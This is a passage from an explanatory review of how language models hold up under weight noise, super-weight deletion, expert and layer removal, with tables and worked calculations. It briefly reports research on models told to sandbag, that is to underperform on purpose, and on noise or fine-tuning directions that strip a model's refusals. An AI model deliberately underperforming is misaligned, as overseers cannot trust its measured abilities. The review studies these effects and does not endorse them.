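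These were small networks that classified digits, clothes and simple photographs, and the result held only when they were much wider than usual. In narrower networks the two sets of weights interfere with each other, so merging them has an effect something like noise as well as shrinking. The repair does not carry over to language models, where shrinking every matrix also changes attention and the balance between blocks.

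### Shrinking compared with noise

Shrinking all the weights by the same factor shortens the weight vector without changing its direction, whereas adding noise changes both its direction and its length. If s is the size of the noise relative to the weights, the cosine of the angle between the old and new weight vectors is about 1/√(1 + s²). The angle is about 6 degrees at s = 0.1 and 27 degrees at s = 0.5, where the noise also makes the vector about 12 per cent longer.

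Dividing every weight by λ undoes the shrinking, apart from rounding errors, but undoing noise requires a copy of the original weights. Shrinking also gives a single curve for each model, while noise requires many random draws to produce a reliable curve.

The transformer derivation gives a reason to doubt that shrinking is always milder than noise. Noise produces independent errors in different blocks, which partly cancel when the blocks' outputs are added, whereas shrinking pushes every block the same way. Shrinking the weights by 10 per cent changes them by the same amount as noise at a relative strength of 0.1, but it weakens every attention score by 19 per cent and every feed-forward contribution by about 27 per cent.

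It isn't clear from these measurements whether shrinking or random noise is worse. When Aizpurua and colleagues replaced the shared values in the layer-10 matrix with random ones in scrambled order, perplexity rose by 7 per cent in Llama 3.1-8B and by 60 to 70 per cent in the other two models, far more than after halving. But halving changed the matrix by half its length, while the scrambled values changed it by 1.4 to 3.1 times its length. A fair test would be to shrink all the matrices of one model by 10, 20 and 50 per cent, add noise at relative strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to a second copy, and measure both loss and task scores.

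## Which abilities fail first, and what does the output look like?

A coding score of 0.45 shows how many programs failed, but not whether a failed program had one wrong symbol or consisted of random characters. Few papers include samples of what their damaged models write. The published samples suggest a rough sequence as damage increases: correct answers, fluent but wrong answers, grammatical nonsense, repetitive loops, and finally random tokens. No study seems to have followed one model through all five stages and counted how often each occurred.

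### From wrong answers to random tokens

Alexos, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Erosion*, gave Mensa-style IQ questions to the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA 2 and added Gaussian noise to its attention and feed-forward matrices. They damaged only the first half of the layers, because even very weak noise in every layer made the model fail completely. Noise with a standard deviation below 0.001 had no visible effect on the replies. Above about 0.003 the model produced single characters and gibberish, so nearly all the decline happened within a threefold range of noise.

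One question asked for the missing numbers in five series, such as 53, 47, __, 35. The undamaged model solved two of the five, including this one (41). At σ = 0.0016 it still wrote a tidy list but got only one answer right. At 0.0027 its whole reply was "22", which fits none of the series.

Answers to verbal questions declined in a similar way. Without noise, LLaMA 2 completed "mother is to girl" with "father is to boy". At a noise level of 0.0016, it wrote "man is to boy", which is fluent but misses the family relationship. At 0.0030, it copied the question, including all the answer options, instead of answering it. At 0.0032, it responded to another set of analogies by inventing a formula, "X (teacup) is to Y (seat)", and then explaining it.

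Peng and colleagues printed replies from LLaMA2-7B-chat at a relative noise strength of 0.5, the strongest they tried. With noise in one direction, the reply to an arithmetic question began "example of a single word aversion to a specific date", which sounds like English but means nothing. With noise in the opposite direction, it began "D in the first:S.: the original:D: 10".

| Stage | Example from a damaged model | Evidence |
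|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41 for the number series | Scores on many tests |
| Fluent but wrong | "man is to boy" | Test scores count the errors, and printed samples show the fluency |
| Grammatical nonsense | "X (teacup) is to Y (seat)" | Printed samples only |
| Loops | The nearest printed case is a reply that copies the question | Alexos and colleagues mention loops but don't count them |
| Random tokens | "D in the first:S.: the original:D: 10" | Printed samples, and a rise in LLaMA2-7B-chat's perplexity beyond a strength of 0.4 |

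The order of the middle stages is the least certain part of the sequence, because researchers choose samples to illustrate a point and each sample comes from one random draw of noise. Grammatical nonsense and loops could just as well be alternative failures at the same noise level.

### Did LLaMA 2 lose mathematics before language?

Alexos and colleagues conclude that LLaMA 2 lost abstract thinking first, then mathematics and finally language. Their only curve for the model combines 50 verbal and 26 numerical questions into a single IQ score, which starts at about 114, fluctuates at low noise and falls more steeply from a noise level of 0.002. Because this score doesn't separate the two kinds of question, their evidence for the order is the model's replies printed in the paper.

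Those replies don't clearly support it. If the natural answers to the five analogies count as correct, such as "a wall is to a window as a face is to an eye", the undamaged model got two right and the model at noise level 0.0016 got one. The score on the number series also fell from two to one at that noise level. At 0.0027, where the model answered the number question with only "22", it also failed a word puzzle. The puzzle asked for a word beginning with L and ending with T that could mean both "register" and "lean" (the answer is "list"), and the model replied that the word on the left was "L" and the word on the right was "T".

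That reply was still a series of grammatical sentences, though. The model could still write sentences after its mathematics failed, but its verbal reasoning seems to have failed at about the same noise level as its mathematics. This is a weaker finding than one subject failing before the other, but it is consistent with the replies from LLaMA2-7B-chat, which stayed fluent when some of their content was wrong.

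Alexos and colleagues also compare the results with dementia. In the clinical studies they cite, trouble finding words comes first, often before any diagnosis, and incomprehensible speech and problems with sentence structure come later. This fits the slip from "father" to "man". But word-finding is part of language, so these studies don't match a sequence in which language fails last. Alexos and colleagues also note that the IQ curve resembles a graph of cognitive decline in Alzheimer's disease. Many unrelated processes produce a curve that falls slowly and then quickly, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a common cause.

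The noise levels may also be misleading. The algorithm in Alexos and colleagues' paper adds new noise to the weights on each pass through the network, and a language model makes one pass per token. If their code followed this exactly and didn't restore the weights between passes, the noise would have built up as each answer got longer. The total from independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so after 100 tokens the noise would have been ten times the stated level. Long answers would then have failed at lower stated levels than short ones, whatever their subject.

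### Fluent replies without refusal

Peng and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B-chat could still write fluently and do arithmetic after noise in its weights had stopped it from refusing harmful requests. But its guidelines for distributing viruses begin with identifying the needs of the person or organisation "you are trying to help", which sounds like advice on designing a product. A classifier that marks this reply as unsafe correctly records a failure to refuse, but the reply isn't evidence that the model could give useful help with a harmful task. To find out, Peng and colleagues would have had to grade the content of the replies as well as check for refusals.

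The order in which abilities fail depends on the model, and refusal doesn't always fail early. Chen and colleagues report that in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the safety basin is about as wide as the basin for general knowledge, while the coding basin is narrower. In their Mistral model, the safety basin is much narrower than the one for general knowledge.

### Naming pictures like a stroke patient

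The most detailed counts of a damaged model's errors come from a naming test for people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. The test has 175 pictures, and a correct answer is usually one word. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 278 patients with those of the image-and-text model LLaVA 1.6.

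The researchers added noise proportional to each weight, one language layer at a time, and left the part that processes images intact. Each run damaged between 10 and 100 per cent of a layer's units, where a unit is one position in the vectors and all the weights attached to it. They ran each of the 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units damaged and noise strength with 50 random seeds. A trained classifier then sorted the answers into the categories that speech therapists use.

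The damaged model called peas "corn", a pen a "pencil" and a pear a "pair". It called a tractor "Ideas" at one setting and "sassd" at another. Averaged over all layers, correct answers fell from 96.5 per cent at the mildest damage to 0.6 per cent at the strongest. Multiplying the noise by the share of damaged units gives a rough measure of severity. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent at a severity of 0.73, for example with noise of about 1.5 times the weight in half the units. Invented words outnumbered correct answers at severities of 1.21 and above.

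How the model failed depended on which layers were damaged. When the last ten layers were damaged, answers changed gradually from correct names to words of related meaning and then to invented words. Damage to the first ten layers led quickly to invented words or no usable answer. Average accuracy was 20 per cent with damage to the first layer and 72 per cent with damage to the last. One likely reason is that an error in the first layer passes through 39 more layers, each of which can distort it further.

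The model's behavior under the most severe damage is less clear. In one analysis, failures to answer dominate at that level, but in another they peak at milder damage and then give way to invented words. These failures are also a mixed category, since refusals, descriptions and empty replies all count as "no response".

Patients show a similar mixture of errors. For 97.8 per cent of them, the researchers found a damaged version of the model that matched their counts in at least six of seven categories. Much of that figure comes from the size of the search, because they chose the best match for each patient from 200,000 damaged versions. With only five randomly chosen settings, 35 per cent of patients had a match this close. When the researchers drew the count in each category separately, which breaks any link between the categories, the figure was 26 per cent. So the model's combinations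 of errors do resemble those of patients.

### Where the errors differ

A damaged model can match patients' error counts without failing on the same pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang and colleagues tested this with 88 patients and the same kind of damage. For each type of answer, they ranked the 175 pictures by how often patients gave it and again by how often the damaged model did, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

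| Type of answer | Correlation between model and patients |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 |
| No response | 0.42 |
| Word similar in both meaning and sound | 0.41 |
| Invented word that resembles the right one | 0.35 |
| Word of related meaning | 0.32 |
| Word that only sounds similar | 0.11 |
| Invented word unlike the right one | 0.08 |

The last two correlations are too small to distinguish from zero. Yang and colleagues had predicted this because LLaVA has no step that assembles a word from its sounds. Its tokeniser picks word fragments by how often they occur in text. A patient's error of saying "mat" for "cat" depends on which words sound alike, which the model doesn't directly represent. It can still produce invented words by joining fragments that don't belong together.

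The other six correlations are moderate. A correlation of 0.50 means that the two rankings share about a quarter of their variation. The pictures that patients found hardest, such as a stethoscope and a microscope, were also hard for the damaged model. But these names are rare words, which could make them hard for patients and the model without any deeper similarity between brains and language models. Some mismatches came from the model's vision instead of its language. It misidentified a ball, an iron and a rake, which patients named easily.

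Patients and the model also fail differently on hard pictures. On 36 pictures, patients' most common error was an invented word that resembled the right one, while the model's most common error on each was giving no response. Patients also produced more of these invented words as the names got longer, but the model didn't. Yang and colleagues describe this as gradual breakdown in patients and all-or-nothing collapse in the model.

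The probabilities behind those answers declined smoothly. Yang and colleagues measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the candidate tokens, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The average was 0.27 for correct answers, about 0.39 for words of related meaning, 0.59 for unrelated words and 0.83 for invented words unlike the right one. This pattern would be expected if noise reduces the right word's lead in probability over other candidates. The closest candidates are often related words, so they overtake it first. As the probabilities even out, unrelated words and stray fragments can be chosen too.

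Some conclusions about individual patients are doubtful. Yang and colleagues report that the model reproduced the errors of severe cases poorly, and they attribute this to errors involving sound. But the correlation between patients' scores on a standard language test and the quality of their best match was −0.75. Higher scores on that test mean milder aphasia, so a negative correlation would mean that milder cases had worse matches. Either the sign or the interpretation must be wrong.

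### When noise raises a score

Noise sometimes raises a score slightly, as it did for LLaMA2-7B-chat in two MMLU subjects and for Qwen2.5-7B in coding. Chance is the simplest explanation, particularly for multiple-choice tests on which the undamaged model does badly.

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 four-option questions right, and noise changes 20 of its answers at random. On average, it loses six correct answers, while about a third of the 14 changed wrong answers, or 4.7, become right. The expected loss is only 1.3 points, and the chance of a net gain is slightly more than one in four. A researcher who tries several noise levels will probably see at least one improvement by chance. Such improvements are less likely on open-ended tests, because random changes almost never turn a wrong program into a working one.

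Noise has also sometimes raised the scores of models that researchers had told to underperform. In the small replication *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on 350 school mathematics problems rose with some random seeds but not others.

Some people hope that damage will make a model more creative. *Neural Mortality*, by the design studio Domestic Data Streamers, proposes a language model that wears out with use. Each reply would weaken the connections that produced it, forcing the model to use less likely ones, which might lead to more surprising ideas. The studio admits it doesn't know how to build such a model.

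The samples from noisy models give this idea little support, since heavy damage made LLaMA 2 repeat itself and copy the questions it was given. But wear from use, unlike random noise, would harm the most heavily used connections first. Such wear is also hard to define in an ordinary transformer, which uses nearly all its weights for every token and has no obvious separate paths.

### What can the order of loss show?

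It is tempting to read the order in which abilities fail as a map of how the model stores them. The reported orders differ, partly because the experiments do:

| Study and model | Noise | Lost earlier | Lasted longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexos and colleagues, LLaMA 2 70B | Same σ for every weight, first half of layers | Number and word puzzles | Grammatical sentences |
| Peng and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B-chat | Scaled to each layer's weights | Refusal | Fluency |
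| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Same σ for every weight | Coding | General knowledge and refusal |
| Chen and colleagues, Mistral 8B | Same σ for every weight | Refusal | General knowledge |
| Yang and colleagues, LLaVA 1.6, last ten layers | Proportional to each weight, one layer at a time | The exact name | Words of related meaning |

Difficulty is one alternative explanation. If a model answers easy questions correctly by a larger margin, those answers will survive more noise, even if the same weights produce the answers to hard questions. Chen and colleagues found wider basins for easier tests, with MMLU's wider than that of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Both tests are multiple-choice, so answer format doesn't easily explain the gap. Chen and colleagues suggest that training reaches flat regions, where small changes to the weights matter little, more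 easily for simple tasks.

Answer length can also affect which abilities fail first. In the earlier calculation, where one wrong token ruins an answer, half of 200-token answers survive when the error's standard deviation is 0.37 times the margin, and half of ten-token answers survive when it is 0.67 times the margin. Long answers such as programs would then fail at little more than half the noise that short answers withstand, even if the model stored both abilities in the same way. Length could explain why coding often fails early, but not why LLaMA2-7B-chat lost refusal before fluency, since a model usually settles whether to refuse in its first few words.

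The case for two abilities being stored separately would be stronger if damage in one place harmed only one of them and damage elsewhere harmed only the other. LLaMA2-7B-chat came close to this pattern, since reversing the noise restored its refusal but spoiled its arithmetic. Difficulty and length can't explain this reversal, because both questions stayed the same.

Even if the reversal held over many questions, it wouldn't prove that refusal and arithmetic use different weights. Noise in a weight matrix produces similar errors only for similar inputs, so its errors on two very different inputs can be nearly independent. One draw of noise may therefore harm refusal and another harm arithmetic, even if both abilities use every weight. Work on connectionist networks gives a similar reason for caution, since cutting connections and adding noise spared opposite categories of object in the same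 network.

Damaging one part of a model at a time is a better way to test whether it stores abilities separately, and damaging different layers of LLaVA did produce different mixtures of errors. But damage to an early layer affects all the later ones, so damaging a layer can make an ability fail even if the ability isn't stored there. A fair comparison would use coding and mathematics problems that the undamaged model solves with similar margins and answers of similar length. It would damage the same small groups of weights for both, over many random draws, and check whether damage to some groups consistently harms only coding or only mathematics.

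## Why can a model absorb random damage yet fail when a few weights are changed?

When Chen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight in Qwen2.5-7B, its scores for safety, mathematics and general knowledge didn't change. But *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one weight to zero left Llama-7B, an early Meta model of about the same size, unable to write text. A layer computes each output number by adding up thousands of products, so independent errors mostly cancel. Errors that push the sum the same way don't cancel, and the other terms can't make up for the loss of one very large term.

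### How noise passes through one layer

The gain of a weight matrix on an input is the length of the output vector divided by the length of the input vector. Noise has a gain too. If the input has length X and every weight receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, each output number picks up an error of about σX. A matrix with m rows produces m output numbers, so the length of the whole error vector is about

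√(m · σ²X²) = σ√m · X

The gain of the noise is σ√m, and it is nearly the same for every input because the noise is independent of the input's direction.

The gain of a trained weight matrix depends heavily on the direction of the input. For an ordinary input, one with no particular relation to the weights, the gain is about r√m, where r is the root-mean-square weight and m is the number of rows. Training also produces a few directions with much higher gain. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a root-mean-square weight of 0.01 and a gain of 20 along its strongest direction, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.005.

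| Input | Gain of the trained weights | Gain of the noise | Error relative to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 × 64 = 0.64 | 0.005 × 64 = 0.32 | 50% |
| Along the strongest direction | 20 | 0.32 | 1.6% |

The input doesn't have to line up exactly with the strongest direction. If the cosine between them is only 0.1, the output is about 2.1 times as long as the input and the error is 15 per cent. Relative noise strength, 0.5 here, therefore overstates the harm to the inputs that a matrix has learned to respond to.

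A matrix can have a gain of 20 with only small weights. A pattern of 16.8 million entries of about ±0.005 is enough if their signs match the input, because the 4,096 products in each output sum then all have the same sign. The noise entries are the same size but have random signs, so most of each sum cancels and the gain is about 64 times smaller.

The pattern survives random damage because each of the matrix's millions of entries contributes very little to it, so the matrix doesn't need to store anything twice. Connectionists made this argument long ago for spreading a memory over many connections.

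### From one layer to the next

Each of the 64 blocks in a 32-layer transformer adds its own error to the running vector. If the errors are independent and equally long, their sum is only eight times as long as one of them. If the blocks' useful contributions point in unrelated directions, their sum also grows eightfold, so the relative error is no worse than for a single block. If the contributions reinforce one another, the relative error shrinks.

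An early error also alters the input to every later layer. If each layer enlarged an error by 10 per cent relative to the signal, an error from the first of 32 layers would be 19 times as large by the end. If each layer shrank it by 10 per cent, only 4 per cent would remain. A small change in how much each layer enlarges or shrinks errors could therefore make a large difference to the output. This may be why damage to LLaVA's first layer did far more harm than damage to its last. Compounding could also make a model break at a real threshold, if stronger noise turned layers that shrink errors into layers that enlarge them.

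Later layers correct errors when they amplify the signal much more than anything else. Suppose the signal lies along the strongest direction of the matrix in the example and arrives with a random error half as long as the signal. The matrix multiplies the signal by 20 and the error by only about 0.64, so the relative error falls from 50 per cent to 1.6 per cent, before counting any noise the matrix itself adds.

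Other parts of a transformer can absorb errors too. If an attention head scores one token 30 higher than the rest, changing that lead by 2 has almost no effect on the attention weights. ReLU outputs zero for both −3 and −2.5, so an error that shifts one to the other has no effect on the output. Normalisation layers don't correct errors like this, because they rescale the signal and the error together. Once an error is too large for these mechanisms, later layers process it as if it were signal, much as the connectionists' reading network could settle on the wrong word when a pattern was too rough.

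### The weight Llama-7B can't do without

The weight that Yu and colleagues set to zero is in Llama-7B's third layer, in the last matrix of the feed-forward block. They call it a super weight. It isn't the largest weight in the model, and as a comparison they set the 7,000 largest other weights to zero:

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
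| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Yu and colleagues describe the damaged model's accuracy as no better than guessing, which slightly overstates the loss. The model scored 39.6 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 0.5 per cent.

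The super weight matters because it multiplies an unusually large entry, which the block's other two matrices produce together. The block adds the product to one position in the running vector, making the value there enormous. Later blocks only add to that vector, so the value persists to the end of the model. Setting the super weight to zero shrinks that value by 75 per cent.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a few values like this, some of them 100,000 times as large as other values. In LLaMA2-7B they occur at positions 1415 and 2533 of the running vector, and only on the starting token and the first full stop or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B feeds position 2533.

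These values hardly depend on the text, so they work like biases. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains that the few tokens carrying them have key and value vectors very different from those of other tokens. Attention then adds nearly the same update to every token. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, trace unusually long token vectors to the direction that the modules producing them amplify most. The strong directions that protect a model from noise can therefore also make it depend on a single number.

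Removing the super weight from Llama-7B makes common function words and punctuation more likely. The probability of "the" roughly doubles, that of a full stop rises about fivefold and that of a comma about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model continues with "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the damaged model's top choice is "the", at 9.0 per cent. When Yu and colleagues restored the very large value but not the weight, the model regained about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also have other effects.

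### Why noise spares the super weight

Additive noise with σ = 0.003 changes a super weight by about 0.003, as it does any other weight. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that a moderate increase slightly improved accuracy, so a super weight's exact value doesn't seem to be critical.

Random deletion is riskier because it can remove a super weight entirely. Deleting 4 per cent of all weights at random gives each one a 4 per cent chance of being removed. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has six super weights, so the chance of removing at least one is 22 per cent. Some random draws could therefore be far more harmful than others, and an average over draws would hide this.

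Noise proportional to each weight also removes the protection, because larger weights get larger errors. The noise that Yang and colleagues used often reverses a weight's sign, and this would apply to super weights too. Such reversals may have contributed to the severe effects of damage to LLaVA's early layers, but testing this would require locating that model's super weights.

### How general super weights are

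Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on ten models. In the five where they used published super weight locations, perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. In the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. That test compares four fixed answers, so a model can still choose the right one when it can no longer write coherent text.

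Subramanian and colleagues deleted the largest weights in the other five models, found no measurable effect, and concluded that the collapse isn't universal. But Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for very large activations, and the super weight in Llama-7B wasn't the largest weight. The five negative results show that size alone is a poor guide to finding super weights, but not that those models have none.

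Changing a few important weights by training can be as harmful as deleting them. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 61 to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen positions in the same type of matrix instead raised accuracy from 61 to 64 per cent.

### Models made of many experts

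Many recent language models use a mixture of experts, in which dozens of smaller blocks, called experts, replace each feed-forward block, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. One might expect this design to protect a model from damage, since no single expert handles every token.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a handful of experts are nevertheless indispensable. They identified them by the same kind of very large activation and then removed them:

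| Model | Experts removed | Maths score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 89.6% → 42.4% (GSM8K) | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 97.6% → 4.0% (MATH-500) | 3.33 → 5.18 |

Removing randomly chosen experts hardly changed any score. Su and colleagues found the same indispensable experts whichever type of text they used, and further training didn't change which experts were indispensable. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these experts are in three successive layers, each of which enlarges the same activation. Removing all three experts eliminated the very large activations and disrupted attention sinks, the tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever the text says.

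The DeepSeek-R1 result is also relevant to the dispute about scoring, because perplexity rose by only about half while scores on a test with long written solutions collapsed.

Setting a single weight to zero in each of these three experts may be enough to make the model fail. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a post for the AI company Ceramic, reports that Qwen3 stopped writing coherently after this change. Its answer to a question about a restaurant began "Oh Oh" and continued with asterisks. Wesel drew this sample at a temperature of 2, which makes any model more erratic, so it exaggerates how garbled the output was. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its reply immediately.

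Three other mixture-of-experts models still wrote coherently after the candidate weights were deleted. Wesel suggests that most such models spread work over their experts more evenly during training, while Qwen3's method allows more specialisation. He didn't test this, and his search covered only one type of matrix, so the other models may have critical weights elsewhere.

These experiments show that a model can have a lot of spare capacity and still have single points of failure. The super weights and super experts maintain a constant signal that every later layer uses, so removing them harms many abilities at once. They don't seem to hold a particular skill or fact.

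### Tiny steps that ruin every ability

Failure from changing a few critical weights is an extreme case of a more general weakness to changes in particular directions. Chen and colleagues searched for the direction in which moving all the weights would harm a model most. They repeatedly adjusted a trial direction to increase the loss along it, resetting its length each time to match that of random noise. In all three models they tested, scores for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety were already at their worst at the smallest step plotted. A very small step is therefore enough, but we can't tell how small because the curves have no points between the intact model and total failure.

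The matrix example shows how such a direction can exist. Independent changes of 0.005 to each weight had a gain of 0.32. Choosing the signs of those changes to match a particular input would raise the gain on that input to about 20, about the same as for the strongest pattern the matrix had learned. An optimiser can look for a pattern that affects many inputs at once, and can coordinate the changes across layers.

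Random noise is extremely unlikely to line up with a harmful direction in weight space. Noise with σ = 0.003 moves Qwen2.5-7B a total distance of 251, but typically only 0.003 along any single direction chosen in advance. A deliberate change can put the whole distance into the harmful direction, moving the model about 84,000 times as far along it. For the noise to have a cosine similarity of even 0.001 with that direction, its component along the direction would have to be 84 standard deviations above average, which has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰.

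Even if there are many harmful directions, random noise moves the model only a little along them. With a million mutually perpendicular harmful directions, the noise would move the model a distance of about 3 within the space they span, little more than 1 per cent of the total distance. Chen and colleagues compare this with adversarial examples, inputs with tiny, carefully chosen changes that make a network fail although most changes of the same size are harmless.

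Noise does eventually do damage, because it moves the model a little in every direction at once. For small noise, the expected rise in loss is about

½σ²(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

where d is the number of weights and λᵢ is the curvature in direction i, meaning how sharply the loss bends upward there. Noise therefore measures the sum of the curvatures and not the largest one. The loss of Chen and colleagues' small GPT-2-style model rose by 0.08 at σ = 0.01, which implies a sum of about 1,600. If all 127 million directions were equally curved, any step would have to be 113 long to raise the loss by that much. If one direction had all the curvature, a step of 0.01 along it would be enough. A noise test gives the same result in both cases, so a wide basin doesn't guarantee that a model is safe from deliberate changes.

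Some harmful directions are more selective than the ones Chen and colleagues searched for. When they moved Qwen2.5-7B in the direction of ten training steps on harmful requests, refusal collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge remained intact. The direction from training on code with hidden security flaws had a much narrower safety basin than the direction from training on secure code, but the two had similarly wide basins for general knowledge. Two abilities that survive similar amounts of random noise can therefore respond very differently to a particular change.

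### Random changes that help

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that noisy copies of larger pretrained models quite often do better than the original on a single task. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that directions which reduce the loss are too rare for random noise to find, much as random noise almost never lines up with a harmful direction.

They measured this with the solution density, the probability that a noisy copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

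δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the score on one task, θ the original weights and ε Gaussian noise. The experiment used 1,000 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models at σ = 0.005. The density was higher in larger models, and on some tasks most of the noisy copies scored higher than the original.

The two findings are compatible because loss on general text averages over many tasks, so it can be near its minimum even when the score on a particular task could still improve. Gan and Isola compared 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that a copy that gained on one task tended to lose on others.

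Other results are harder to reconcile. In Chen and colleagues' tests, noise at σ = 0.005 halved Qwen2.5-7B's coding score, yet Gan and Isola found many copies of models from the same family that improved at that strength. The programming exercises may be more fragile than the mathematics problems Gan and Isola used. But if one random direction makes a model better at a task and another makes it worse, Chen and colleagues' claim that random directions give nearly identical results can't hold for every task.

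Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, typically makes thousands of noisy copies of a model, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. They chose the best copies on one set of problems and tested them on another to guard against lucky gains. RandOpt raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K from 79.8 to 87.1 per cent. Voting accounts for part of the improvement, since it also helps models trained by standard methods, and a single selected copy did substantially worse than 50.

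Much of the rest comes from better formatting. RandOpt scored 86.7 per cent on the same test under a strict marking scheme that required answers in the right format. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong. So about three-fifths of the gain came from formatting. The remaining gain is evidence that some noisy copies, voting together, solve problems the original doesn't.

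A small experiment suggests that the specialists among a network's neighbours come from the variety in its training data. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue several kinds of curve, such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves. Adding noise to its weights produced copies that continued the same input in different ways, and some continued a straight line better than the original. When they trained the network only on straight lines, noise couldn't improve it because it was already nearly perfect. Adding noise to an untrained network barely changed its output.

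*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a noisy copy improves when the noise pushes the model into a state that uses an ability it already has. Gröger, Wen and Brbić studied LoRA, a further-training method that adds a small learned correction to each weight matrix, in 18 language models. Most of what LoRA added was the same for every input. They then replaced the correction with a single learned vector per layer, added unchanged for every input. Averaged over 17 tasks, this raised accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent for LoRA.

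Noise can produce a constant push of this kind. If μ is the average input to a matrix and E is the noise in its weights, an input z receives the extra output

Ez = Eμ + E(z − μ)

The term Eμ is the same for every input. It is a random vector with a few thousand entries, so its cosine with any helpful direction is typically about 1/64, compared with 1/84,000 for directions among all seven billion weights. That makes it more plausible that a few thousand tries could find a useful shift.

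This kind of redundancy means that many nearby settings of the weights perform a task well. We can infer little from it about how many copies of the ability any one setting contains. We also shouldn't expect noise to supply facts that a model never learned.

### Removing whole layers

Deleting a layer is a more direct test of whether a model has parts to spare. *PIP* (2025) removed selected layers from OPT, a family of language models from Meta, and measured perplexity without retraining:

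| Model | All layers | 12.5% removed | 21–22% removed | 29–31% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

The decline speeds up, but no single step takes the models from good to useless. The layers to remove were selected using PIP, so these figures are more favourable than random selection would give. They also measure next-token prediction, and long written answers may fail sooner.

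Models can lose more layers if they are retrained afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed layers and then trained the models to turn passages into vectors that represent their meaning. The final training loss hardly rose until 30 to 40 per cent of the layers were gone. But further training can make up for the missing layers, and representing a passage may need fewer layers than writing one.

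A transformer tolerates the loss of a layer because the running vector bypasses each block, so it continues without that layer's two contributions. If a 32-layer model's 64 contributions were equally long and unrelated in direction, removing one layer would change the final vector by about 18 per cent of its length, before counting the effect on later blocks. Removing ten would change it by 56 per cent. This estimate doesn't apply to a layer that creates a very large activation, because its contribution is far larger than the others.

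### Self-repair and spare copies

A model might also survive the loss of a part because later blocks compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. Normalisation produces a weak form of this without any later block having to do anything new. Suppose a block supplies a quarter of the running vector's squared length and 1 unit of a margin of 6. Removing the block cuts the margin to 5 but also shortens the vector, so the next normalisation layer scales up what remains by about 15 per cent, which brings the margin back to 5.8.

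Self-repair in the stronger sense means that later blocks change their own contributions when an earlier block is removed. A model may score well after losing a layer because that layer mattered little, so testing for this requires recording what each later block adds before and after the removal. Whatever self-repair Llama-7B has, its 29 later layers couldn't make up for one missing super weight.

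Gröger and colleagues' results come closer to showing duplicated function. They split what LoRA adds into a component shared by all inputs and a component that varies with the input, then ran the model with each one alone. If the components did separate jobs, the shares of LoRA's improvement that each preserved should add up to about 100 per cent.

| What the model had to learn | Kept with the shared component only | Kept without the shared component | Sum |
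|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% | 146% |
| Simple rules, such as repeating the last word | 92% | 57% | 149% |
| Arbitrary codes and lookup tables | 74% | 26% | 100% |

The overlap is large for the tasks and simple rules, where the original model already had most of the ability, but there is none for arbitrary codes, which it could learn only from the new examples. Part of the overlap could arise because scores have a ceiling, which half of a correction may be enough to reach. The sums also depend on the method, since two other ways of removing the shared component preserved 84 and 75 per cent of the improvement on the tasks. Still, the contrast suggests that a model has several ways to reach a widely practised ability but may have only one way to recall something it has just memorised.

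## Do size, training and type of model change how much damage it can take?

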